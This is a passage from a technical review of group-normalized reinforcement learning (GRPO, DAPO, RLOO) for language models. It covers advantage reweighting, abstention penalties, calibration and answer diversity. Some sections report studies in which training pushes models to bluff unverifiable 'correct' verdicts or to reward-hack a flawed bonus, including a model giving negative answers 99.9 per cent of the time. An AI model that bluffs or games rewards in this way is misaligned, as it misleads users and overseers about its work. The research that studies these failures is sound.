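where M measures how far the prompt lies from the anchor and λ is a constant. D is +1 for correct answers to hard prompts and wrong answers to easy ones, and −1 for the rest. With M = 0.3 and λ = 1.3, a correct answer to a hard prompt counts 1.75 times as much as before, and a wrong answer 0.96 times.

They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems with groups of eight. Besides GRPO and *DAPO*'s algorithm they used GSPO, a variant that limits policy changes for whole responses instead of single tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, without and with HA-DW:

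| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

HA-DW did better in 42 of the 45 individual comparisons. Over five runs of GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, it gained 1.4 to 3.2 points on each benchmark, with standard deviations of at most about 0.6. The method also lengthens responses, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of 120 million generated tokens. The average gain fell from 2.2 points to 1.5. On tests of instruction following, science questions and tool use, average gains ranged from zero to 2.3 points.

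### Removing bias or reweighting prompts?

Much less of the evidence supports the explanation. Yang and colleagues looked for the bias directly by comparing groups of eight responses with 128 responses to the same prompts. They took 50 prompts from each of two datasets for which exactly one of the eight responses was correct. If the group mean of 1/8 was too high, fewer than 16 of the 128 responses should be correct. That happened for 24 of the 50 prompts from one dataset and 15 of the 50 from the other. For prompts with exactly one wrong response, the corresponding counts were 12 and 21.

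Yang and colleagues read these counts as signs that correct answers get too little credit and wrong ones too little penalty. But in 128 of the 200 cases, the group mean was accurate or wrong in the other direction. The selection also doesn't suit the theorem, which fixes a prompt's true success rate and averages over its groups. Selecting prompts by the result of one group includes many whose true success rate is higher than that group's mean. A better check would sort prompts by their success rate in the 128 responses, then draw many groups of eight from each prompt, though the theorem is simple enough not to need checking.

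Varying the group size is a more informative test of whether this error limits training. Going from eight to 16 responses reduces the error in the mean of mixed groups by 70 per cent at p = 0.1, and by about half at p = 0.01. If the error were limiting training, larger groups should produce much of the gain from HA-DW. But GRPO with 16 responses averaged 47.0 on the five benchmarks, only half a point more than with eight, while HA-DW with eight reached 48.7.

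The best value of λ doesn't fit the explanation either. Take a mixed group with one pass in eight on a prompt with p = 0.1. Removing the average error means multiplying the group mean by 0.57. The correct answer's advantage then rises by only 6 per cent, from 0.875 to 0.929, while the penalty for each wrong answer falls by 43 per cent. For HA-DW to give the correct answer that value, λ could be at most 1.06, whatever M is. In training, values of 1.3 and 1.5 worked best, with averages of 48.7 and 48.6. A value of 0.8 gave 47.2, and 0.5 gave no gain. (Why λ matters this much is unclear, since the AdamW optimizer largely cancels a factor common to all advantages.)

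Reweighting is a simpler explanation. The average directions of passing and failing responses, ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p), lie along the same line, so changing the relative weight of passes and fails can't turn the average update on a single prompt. It only changes the update's length. For a given M, HA-DW multiplies the average update on a hard prompt by

$$\lambda\left[(1-p)\,e^{M}+p\,e^{-M}\right]$$

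and swaps p and 1 − p on an easy one. With M = 0.3, prompts at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent both get 29 per cent more weight than a prompt at the anchor. Yang and colleagues describe their method as shifting learning from easy prompts to hard ones, but on average it gives more weight to both extremes.

Their ablations are consistent with this. Replacing the moving anchor with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 kept 1.3 to 1.6 points of the 2.2-point gain. Applying the weights only to hard prompts kept 1.7 points. On the benchmark MATH500, the improvement was concentrated in the hardest problems, where it was 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues take that as indirect evidence of the bias, but extra weight on hard prompts would produce the same pattern even without any bias. The extra weight also makes HA-DW more sensitive to verifier errors. When they reversed the verifier's verdicts on some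 of the hard prompts, its advantage over GRPO shrank to 0.6 points.

Other researchers weight hard prompts without appealing to estimation bias. *Harder Is Better* (2026) gives each question a weight that falls exponentially with its group's mean reward, on the ground that GRPO's updates differ in size between questions. *MCPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's coefficient for a prompt peaks at a success rate of one half and falls to zero at the extremes. That would be true of infinitely large groups too, so it isn't a sampling error. (The coefficient also leaves out the contrast between passes and fails, which grows toward the extremes.)

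However, giving hard prompts extra weight doesn't reliably beat the alternatives. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compares GRPO with GRPO-LEAD, which gives hard prompts more weight, and Dr. GRPO, which gives them less. Both methods brought similar small gains over GRPO in single-attempt accuracy. On one benchmark, accuracy was 76.5 per cent for GRPO, 77.8 for GRPO-LEAD and 77.2 for Dr. GRPO. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 10.3, 11.0 and 11.0 per cent.

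HA-DW also makes the advantages in a group add up to more than zero on hard prompts and less than zero on easy ones, which a single weight per prompt would not do. This affects the noise in each step and how strongly training suppresses wrong answers. Separating this effect from reweighting would require comparing HA-DW with a single weight per prompt that lengthens the average update by the same amount. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results support HA-DW as a training method but not the claim that it works by removing bias.

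## Gambles, abstention and confidence under small-group normalization

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. One always earns a reward of 0.6. The other is a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.55, so a method that maximizes expected reward should discourage it.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 to the better response and −1 to the worse one. When one response takes the sure reward and the other gambles, the gamble gets +1 in 55 per cent of draws and −1 in the other 45. Its average advantage is +0.10, so training makes it more likely. (If both responses gamble, their advantages cancel, so such groups don't move the model from one way of answering to the other.)

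If the gamble instead pays 10 with probability 0.2, it averages 2, more than three times the sure reward, but it loses four times out of five. Its average advantage is −0.60, so training discourages it. Without the division, the two gambles' average advantages would be −0.025 and +0.70, which have the right signs.

The table lists the average standardized advantage of a gambling response in larger groups when exactly half of the responses gamble.

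| Group size G | Pays 1 with probability 0.55 | Pays 10 with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| 4 | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| 8 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 16 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Infinite | −0.07 | +0.24 |

Both errors are finite-sample biases that shrink as G grows, but at different rates. Groups of 8 are enough to get the sign right for the frequent small win, while the rarer large win requires groups of 16. A gamble that pays 200 with probability 0.01 also averages 2, but would require groups of roughly 600.

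A small group without a win contains only zeros and sure rewards, so every gamble in it scores below the group average. When a gamble wins, the size of the win has little effect on its standardized reward, because standardization compresses outliers, as it does with graded rewards. Standardizing rewards within small groups therefore favours frequent small gains over rare large ones.

The number of gambles in a group matters as well as its size. Suppose that only one response gambles and the other G − 1 take the sure reward. The gamble then gets the highest possible advantage, √(G − 1), if it wins, and −√(G − 1) if it loses. With a winning probability of p, the average is

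$$\mathbb{E}[A]=(2p-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

The sign depends only on whether the gamble wins more than half the time, however large the group or the payoff. For a behaviour the model rarely tries, the sign is the same in a group of 64 as in a group of two.

### Quantile rewards favour frequent wins too

Quantile rewards produce the same preference even with infinitely many reference samples. If ties count as half a win, the average quantile of a way of answering is its chance of beating a random reference response, so the margin of victory has no effect.

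Suppose the reference policy chooses the sure reward and the gamble equally often. With the gamble that pays 1, gambling has an average quantile of 0.525 and the sure reward has 0.475. With the gamble that pays 10, gambling has 0.35 and the sure reward has 0.65. In both cases the option with the lower average reward gets the higher score. This is a population effect, and more samples don't remove it because the empirical quantile is already unbiased. The win rates that Wang, Li and colleagues computed within groups of images have the same property.

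Transforming the quantile can reverse the preference. The exponential that Balashankar and colleagues use for best-of-4 gives the rare win so much weight that gambling for 10 averages 0.12 of the maximum reward, against 0.03 for the sure reward. Under the logarithm, which penalizes low quantiles most, the frequent gamble for 1 averages −1.06, below the sure reward's −0.74. Developers can therefore choose a transformation that favors or discourages gambling, but they can't make the reward depend on the size of a win, since a payoff of 10 and one of 1,000 have the same rank.

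Ranks discard the size of the differences between rewards. This is a fault when the reward counts something real, such as money earned or tests passed, because the developer wanted that information. It matters less when a reward model's scores are reliable only as an ordering, since a lead of 9.4 may then mean little more than a lead of 0.4.

### Bluffs and checkable attempts

The choice between a sure reward and an uncertain one also arises when developers try to train models to be honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must say whether a Python function is correct. The model can either report a bug and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or say that the function is correct, which no test can confirm.

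Their reward is r for a counterexample that the checker accepts and b for the verdict "correct", which is not checked. If the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always receives b. Looking for a counterexample is an attempt, which receives r with probability p and zero otherwise. In a group of G responses, k of which bluff, an attempt's mean-centred advantage averages (pr − b)k/G. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the bluffs' average advantage has the opposite sign.

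A group of any size that contains both attempts and bluffs therefore favours attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold with mean-centred advantages and groups of eight, measuring p before training. They used seven combinations of task and starting model, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The tasks included the Python task, school mathematics with the option of abstaining, and Datalog, a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In Datalog, the model receives b for claiming without proof that the statement follows. It receives r only if it says that the statement doesn't follow and lists everything that does.

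No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20 per cent of the time. Some runs slightly below 1 also survived, because a checker rewards only valid attempts, which trains the model to make better ones. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, the rate of honest verdicts in all four runs fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent.

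As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker survived and two were undecided. A very high reward for attempts caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models classified only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 before training.

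In an appendix, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate the effect of also dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 Datalog problems on which the honest verdict was right, and estimated the success rate of attempts on each problem. Then they summed over every possible composition of a group of eight. With mean-centred advantages alone, the average push changes sign at a ratio of 1.00 if the model bluffs equally often on all problems, and at 0.97 with the measured bluffing rates. When the advantages are also divided by the standard deviation, it changes sign at 0.77.

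Since p is also 0.77 for this model, the new threshold is r = b, so an attempt's reward needs to be only slightly higher than a bluff's. If r is just above b and all the attempts in a group succeed, the rewards differ only by r − b. Their spread is equally small, so dividing by it gives the attempts a full-sized advantage.

How much of this shift would fade in larger groups depends on how success rates vary. Suppose first that attempts succeed 77 per cent of the time on every problem, that half of each group attempts, and that r is just above b. The average standardized advantage of an attempt is then +0.05 in groups of eight, −0.21 in groups of 16 and −0.36 in infinite groups, so the shift in this case is finite-sample bias.

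Suppose instead that attempts always succeed on half the problems and succeed 54 per cent of the time on the other half. The overall rate is still 77 per cent, but the average advantage is +0.23 even in infinite groups. Division gives too much weight to the problems on which attempts always succeed, where the reward gaps are small. This is a population effect, so larger groups would not remove it. Bottman and Oblomkov note that the threshold depends on both the group size and the spread of success rates, but don't separate the two contributions.

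They did not train with the division, so the prediction is untested. A suitable test would be the easier Datalog task at a ratio of 0.80, where both of their seeds collapsed. At that ratio, division should turn the push on these problems toward attempts. The test wouldn't be completely clean, because problems on which the claim "it follows" is true also pull the model toward that verdict early in training. The calculation leaves those problems out.

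In this example division would help honesty, but only because the attempts usually succeed. On a harder task with p = 0.3 and r = 5b, the average reward for an attempt is 1.5 times that for a bluff. But once attempts are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, their average advantage is −0.4√(G − 1), and increasing r cannot make it positive.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers who want a model to admit ignorance often pay 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three payoffs gives the same choice as before: abstaining pays λ for certain, and answering pays 1 + λ with probability p. Answering has the higher average reward when p exceeds

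$$t^*=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

a threshold that goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only if it is at least 82 per cent likely to be right.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can replace this threshold with one half. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers a question in well under one response in G. Most of its groups contain only abstentions and produce no update, and almost all the others contain a single answer. That answer gets +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

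If the model gets a question right 70 per cent of the time and λ = 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the best policy under the scoring rule is never to answer. Yet when answers are rare, their average advantage is positive, and training makes them more common. Once groups regularly contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and training makes answers less common. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles between these regimes, at a level proportional to 1/G. For this question and large groups, it settles at roughly 3.6 answers per group, which is about 6 per cent of responses at G = 64 and 1.4 per cent at G = 256.

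The error can also go in the opposite direction. With a mild penalty of λ = 0.25, a model should answer whenever it is right more than 20 per cent of the time. If it is right 30 per cent of the time but rarely answers, division discourages the few answers it gives. With λ = 1, the threshold is already one half, so division changes nothing. Che and colleagues point out that two published methods that reduced false answers without runaway refusal both used λ = 1.

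At a fixed answer rate, a larger group restores the intended penalty, so this is a finite-sample effect. But no group size is always large enough, because a model that learns to abstain on a question keeps lowering its answer rate until it averages fewer than one answer per group, whatever the group size G. Discarding groups in which every response abstains doesn't help, because the expected reward push per generated response stays the same.

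Che and colleagues checked the prediction on questions from two trivia datasets, using a four-parameter decision rule that took its input from a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B and chose between answering and abstaining. With groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9, the measured push on rare answers didn't depend on the penalty. The answer rate at which the behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size quadrupled, close to the predicted factor of 4. This confirms the arithmetic on real questions but doesn't show how often full fine-tuning enters this regime.

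Their training of the whole model shows that the opposite failure, abstaining too much, can occur without division. They used RLOO, whose average update is unbiased, on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering every question lost points on average. On held-out questions that the model could answer correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps. This median stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

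Training on the hard questions made the model abstain on them, and it began to abstain on the easy ones too because the same parameters control both. The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent this, because its effect on the decision to answer vanishes along with the reward's when answers become rare. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median probability also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. A developer therefore can't assume that normalization is the cause when a model abstains too much.

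Dropping the division by the standard deviation also causes a problem when penalties are large. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow different confidence targets, so that it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target t stated in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), which is −1 at a target of 50 per cent and −99 at 99 per cent. With mean-centred advantages, prompts with high targets can dominate the shared gradient.

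The paper's remedy is to shrink all three rewards by a factor that depends only on the prompt's target. Multiplying by 1 − t, for instance, gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This bounds the penalty and leaves the best decision unchanged. Unlike the group's standard deviation, the factor doesn't depend on which responses the model produced, so it adds no sampling error.

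### A reliable reward beside an unreliable one

Developers often add a second reward to the one for correctness, such as a bonus for short answers. If a model can earn the bonus without solving the problem, it again chooses between a sure payoff and an uncertain one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a simplified setting with three actions. Taking the shortcut always earns the bonus, attempting the problem earns the correctness reward with probability ρ, and the third action earns nothing. Another parameter sets how often a single response earns both rewards.

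When the two rewards have equal weight, training provably ends with the shortcut from any starting point, as long as ρ is below 1 and the model can't always earn both. The proof covers GRPO, mean-centred advantages and the exact policy gradient. Starting from 45 per cent attempts and 5 per cent shortcuts, with ρ = 0.9, training with the exact gradient took 19,637 steps to make the shortcut 99 per cent likely, and GRPO with groups of eight took 10,235. Both favoured the shortcut because it has the higher expected total reward, so this outcome results from the choice of reward rather than from sampling error.

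Sampling error appears when the bonus has a lower weight. Expected reward favours the attempt as long as the bonus is worth less than ρ times the correctness reward. Li and colleagues calculated the corresponding limit for GRPO with groups of eight, when no response can earn both rewards:

| Success rate of attempts ρ | Limit under expected reward | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% attempts |
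|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Each entry is the largest bonus, relative to the correctness reward, at which training still selects the attempt. A 1 means that training selects the attempt for any bonus smaller than the correctness reward, and a 0 means that it selected the shortcut even when the bonus was one thousandth of that reward.

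Abstention follows the same pattern as the gambles in groups of two. When attempts usually succeed, the abstention bonus can be larger than it should be before GRPO favors abstaining, and when they usually fail, a smaller bonus is enough. The initial attempt rate matters because, when attempts are rare, a group usually contains at most one. Training then discourages attempts if their success rate is below one half, however large the reward for success. In a group with no successful attempt, the rewards take only two values, and dividing by their standard deviation turns even a tiny abstention bonus into a full-sized advantage.

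Li and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics with a flawed bonus for giving a negative final answer, which is correct on about 5 per cent of the problems. They weighted the bonus at 0.1 and correctness at 0.9. Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers 99.9 per cent of the time and solved 4 per cent of the problems within four attempts, compared with 48 per cent when they rewarded only correctness. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided this collapse with the same weights and solved 62 per cent.

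The paper presents the first result as consistent with the missing safe weight under GRPO, but expected reward alone could explain it. With these weights, the shortcut has the higher expected reward wherever the success rate is below about 11 per cent. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 14 per cent of held-out problems within four attempts, so its success rate must have been below 11 per cent on most of them. Separating the two explanations would require a run with the same weights and no division. The reported runs without division all used equal weights, for which theory predicts a collapse with or without division.

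The paper's remedy is to give the bonus only when the answer is also correct, so that the shortcut brings no reward. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B solved 49 per cent of the problems and gave negative answers 3 per cent of the time.

### Overconfident forecasts

A model can also express uncertainty by stating a probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. A model that states a probability p̂ is rewarded with the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is log p̂ if the event occurs and log(1 − p̂) if it doesn't. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that stating the true probability earns the highest reward on average.

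The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a table that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. When trained with GRPO, it moved to 0.99 wherever the true probability was above one half and to 0.01 wherever it was below. When trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it learned the true probabilities almost exactly.

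The second experiment used real biology. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. Bereket and Leskovec took the outcomes from a published laboratory dataset and trained with groups of four. They measured calibration by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies:

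| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. Accuracy here measures only whether the forecast was on the right side of one half, so the problem barely affects it. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same training step as the other methods, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early in the run. The 0.292 is therefore the result of continued training with division, and stopping earlier might have given a better forecaster.

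A short calculation explains the drift to the extremes. Suppose that the forecasts in a group cluster around a value c, with a small standard deviation τ, and that one forecast exceeds the average by δ. If the event happens, that forecast earns about δ/c more than the average. If it doesn't, the forecast earns about δ/(1 − c) less. Averaged over outcomes with true probability p, the mean-centred advantage is approximately

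$$p\,\frac{\delta}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{\delta}{1-c}=\frac{(p-c)\,\delta}{c(1-c)}$$

This pushes forecasts up when c is below p and down when c is above it, so they settle at the truth. But the rewards in the group have standard deviation τ/c if the event happens and τ/(1 − c) if it doesn't. Dividing by these cancels the factors that made the scoring rule proper:

$$p\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}-(1-p)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}=(2p-1)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

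If p is above one half, higher forecasts are better wherever the forecasts currently lie. The same factor, 2p − 1, governed the lone gamble. A forecast of 0.99 on an event with probability 0.7 wins more often than it loses, and the division in the normalization discards the size of its losses.

This calculation doesn't depend on group size, and Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias when they estimated average advantages with groups of 1,000. The overconfidence is therefore a population effect, but it still comes from sampling, because all the forecasts in a group, however many, are scored against the same single outcome. If developers could repeat the experiment and score each forecast against its own result, a large group would have one standard deviation for both outcomes, and dividing by it would change only the length of the average step.

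This matters when a model states its confidence in its own answers. If the responses to a question contain different answers, some right and some wrong, each forecast has its own outcome and the distortion fades in large groups. The distortion remains to the extent that the responses are right or wrong together, as when a model keeps giving the same answer.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence that the model has found, and σ_k the standard deviation of the reward across the model's forecasts if outcome k occurs. They prove that, as G goes to infinity, standardized training pushes the forecasts as if the true probabilities were

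$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many forecasts, so it confirms that the distortion is not an error of small groups.

The false target depends on the current forecasts and can be above or below the true probability. With two outcomes and a true probability of 0.7, the target is 0.84 when the forecasts cluster at 0.7. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.92, which is the runaway overconfidence seen in the simulation. But if the forecasts cluster at 0.4, the target is 0.61, which is less confident than the truth.

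With three outcomes, the division can even change which outcome is rated most likely. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards vary twice as much when the first outcome occurs, the targets are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. So the division often causes overconfidence, but not always.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, by training it to search news articles and forecast real events. They used two proper scoring rules, the log-likelihood and the Brier score (the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome), each with and without the division. Under both rules, dividing made the forecasts progressively worse by both measures, while the share of events for which the model gave the actual outcome the highest probability stayed about the same.

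Most of the loss was in calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed this. The proof covers only how the model turns fixed evidence into probabilities. In training, the model also chose what to search for, and the experiment shows that the distortion is large enough to matter in that setting.

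## Rare and varied answers in small groups

Many prompts have several good answers, and a user who samples more than one response gains little if they are all the same. Group methods such as GRPO often make a model's answers more alike, and some researchers attribute this to small groups. Three mechanisms could contribute. A small group often contains no rare correct answers. Chance differences between groups can add up until one of several equally good answers displaces the others. If a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as it does with a bonus for variety, subtracting the group mean changes what training optimizes.

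### Correct answers that a group misses

Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 45 per cent of the time, a rare correct answer 5 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. An answer with probability ρ is absent from a group of G responses with probability (1 − ρ)^G, so a group of eight contains no instance of the rare answer 66 per cent of the time.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out that a miss affects training only if the group is mixed. With a success rate of p, the probability of a mixed group without the rare answer is

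$$(1-\rho)^G-(p-\rho)^G-(1-p)^G$$

The first term covers all groups without the rare answer. The other two remove the groups in which every response gives some other correct answer and those in which every response is wrong.

| Group size G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare answer absent | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Rare answer absent from a mixed group | 45% | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

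Very small groups are often unanimous, and large groups usually contain the rare answer, so these misses are most frequent at sizes in between.

But a miss doesn't bias the mean-centred update, because the groups that contain the rare answer make up for the others on average. Kim and Barke calculate that one appearance supplies 1/(Gρ) times the answer's average contribution to the update, or 2.5 times in this example. The model therefore learns rare answers in large, infrequent steps.

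### Random drift

Because these jumps are random, they can change the mix of correct answers even if they cancel on average. Take two equally good answers, and let q be the share of correct responses that give the first one. In a simplified model of training, each step moves q a fraction η of the way toward the first answer's share among N sampled correct responses. That share averages q, so q doesn't change on average. But the chance that two random correct responses differ, 2q(1 − q), shrinks on average by the factor

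$$1-\frac{\eta^2}{N}$$

When η = 1, the model copies its sample, and the factor is 1 − 1/N, which *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) derives for repeated resampling. Starting from an even split with N = 8, ten such steps reduce the chance that two answers differ from 50 to 13 per cent. With η = 0.1, halving that chance takes about 550 steps for N = 8 and 4,400 for N = 64. Larger groups therefore slow the drift but do not stop it. If developers also raise the learning rate with the square root of the group size, as some do, η² grows in proportion to N and the drift per step stays the same.

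Eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's share stays constant on average, so its chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share. The rare answer in the first example makes up a tenth of the correct responses, so it would disappear nine times out of ten, even though the average update doesn't reduce its share.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the term to GRPO and notes that the random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√G. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses an idealized version of training in which GRPO's average update leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged. Sampling noise then moves these ratios at random until a few answers dominate.

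That neutrality depends on how the policy's parameters determine its probabilities. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, called a logit, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The average update then raises the logits of correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities, here 0.45 and 0.05, so the gap between them widens. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this model the correct answer that starts out most common eventually displaces the others, whatever the group size. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduces this outcome in a simulation with three correct outputs.

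A language model's answers share parameters, so neither idealization describes the model exactly. The difference between them affects the choice of remedy, because larger groups slow random drift but don't remove a push that is present in the average update.

### Experiments with different group sizes

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with five group sizes. The table shows pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct:

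| Group size | Before training | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.9% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 38.4% | 39.2% |
| pass@256 | 70.5% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 70.1% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose with group size, while pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight. Correct solutions that had been rare before training became rarer, and this effect was also largest at eight. Plyusov and colleagues describe the pattern as qualitatively consistent with the formula for missed answers.

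Their other results suggest that step size matters too. With groups of eight, lowering the learning rate raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2 per cent, almost as high as with groups of 32, and pass@1 rose slightly as well. The chance of missing a rare answer in a given group doesn't depend on the learning rate, but drift does, through η². Smaller steps also keep the model closer to its starting point, which alone could preserve rare answers.

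A lower pass@256 also does not necessarily mean less variety on any one prompt. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes with only one accepted route each, and pass@k still fell during training. The model had stopped finding the accepted route on some mazes, so it solved fewer prompts rather than losing alternative answers to them.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a policy over 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct outputs lost probability when groups were small, but none did with the largest groups, of 51,200. However, the simulated loss multiplies each advantage by the sampled output's probability, whereas GRPO multiplies it by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. A rare correct output therefore gets too little credit when it is sampled to offset the probability it loses when it is not, so the simulation probably overstates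 the harm of small groups.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 when training language models. On hard problems, larger groups mainly improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. This agrees with the recovery in pass@256 at group sizes above eight, but the study did not test smaller groups, so it cannot confirm the pattern below eight.

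d'Aliberti and colleagues measured variety directly, with tasks such as graph colouring and programming in which a program can tell whether two correct answers are really different. After training Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 16, they found less variety in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of task. Increasing the group size to 24 in a separate test made almost no difference. The chance that two correct responses differed was 0.4 per cent with 16 responses and 0.8 per cent with 24, while a method that kept retraining on stored examples of each solution reached 38 per cent. This fits a push in the average update, but a change from 16 to 24 is small, and drift that had already run its course would look the same.

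### How the baseline changes a group reward

Developers often try to preserve variety by rewarding it, for instance with a bonus for each response's average distance from its groupmates. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, even in small groups, the mean distance between pairs matches the full sample's diversity on average. But a variety bonus makes the groupmates' rewards depend on the response being scored, which causes trouble when their mean is the baseline. This leave-one-out baseline is harmless for ordinary rewards, which don't have that dependence.

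Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate the consequences. They write K for the group size and use mean-centred advantages. For a response y, let own(y) be its own average reward over random groupmates, and ext(y) the average total reward of those K − 1 groupmates. If J is the average reward in a group and v(y) the direction that makes y more likely, the true gradient is

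$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathrm{own}(y)+\mathrm{ext}(y)\right)v(y)\right]$$

The leave-one-out advantage of a given response averages own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1), so the average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u^{\mathrm{LOO}}]=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathrm{own}(y)-\frac{1}{K-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\right)v(y)\right]$$

Subtracting the full group mean only multiplies this by (K − 1)/K. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response and drops out. With group-dependent rewards, a response that raises the rewards of others in its group should get credit, but the baseline penalizes it instead. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each response gains only by beating the others.

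A distance bonus shows how much is lost. Let D(y) be the average distance between y and a fresh response from the model. A response gets an average bonus of D(y) itself. It also enters each groupmate's bonus with weight 1/(K − 1), which adds up to another D(y) over the K − 1 groupmates. The true gradient therefore gives D(y) a weight of 2, and the group baseline gives it 1 − 1/(K − 1). The share of the bonus that remains is

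$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

which is 0 for K = 2, 1/3 for K = 4 and 3/7 for K = 8. In a group of two, both responses are equally far from each other, so they get the same bonus and subtracting the mean cancels it. Larger groups raise the share toward one half but never beyond it. They remove the penalty for helping groupmates, whose weight is 1/(K − 1), without ever adding the credit that the true gradient includes.

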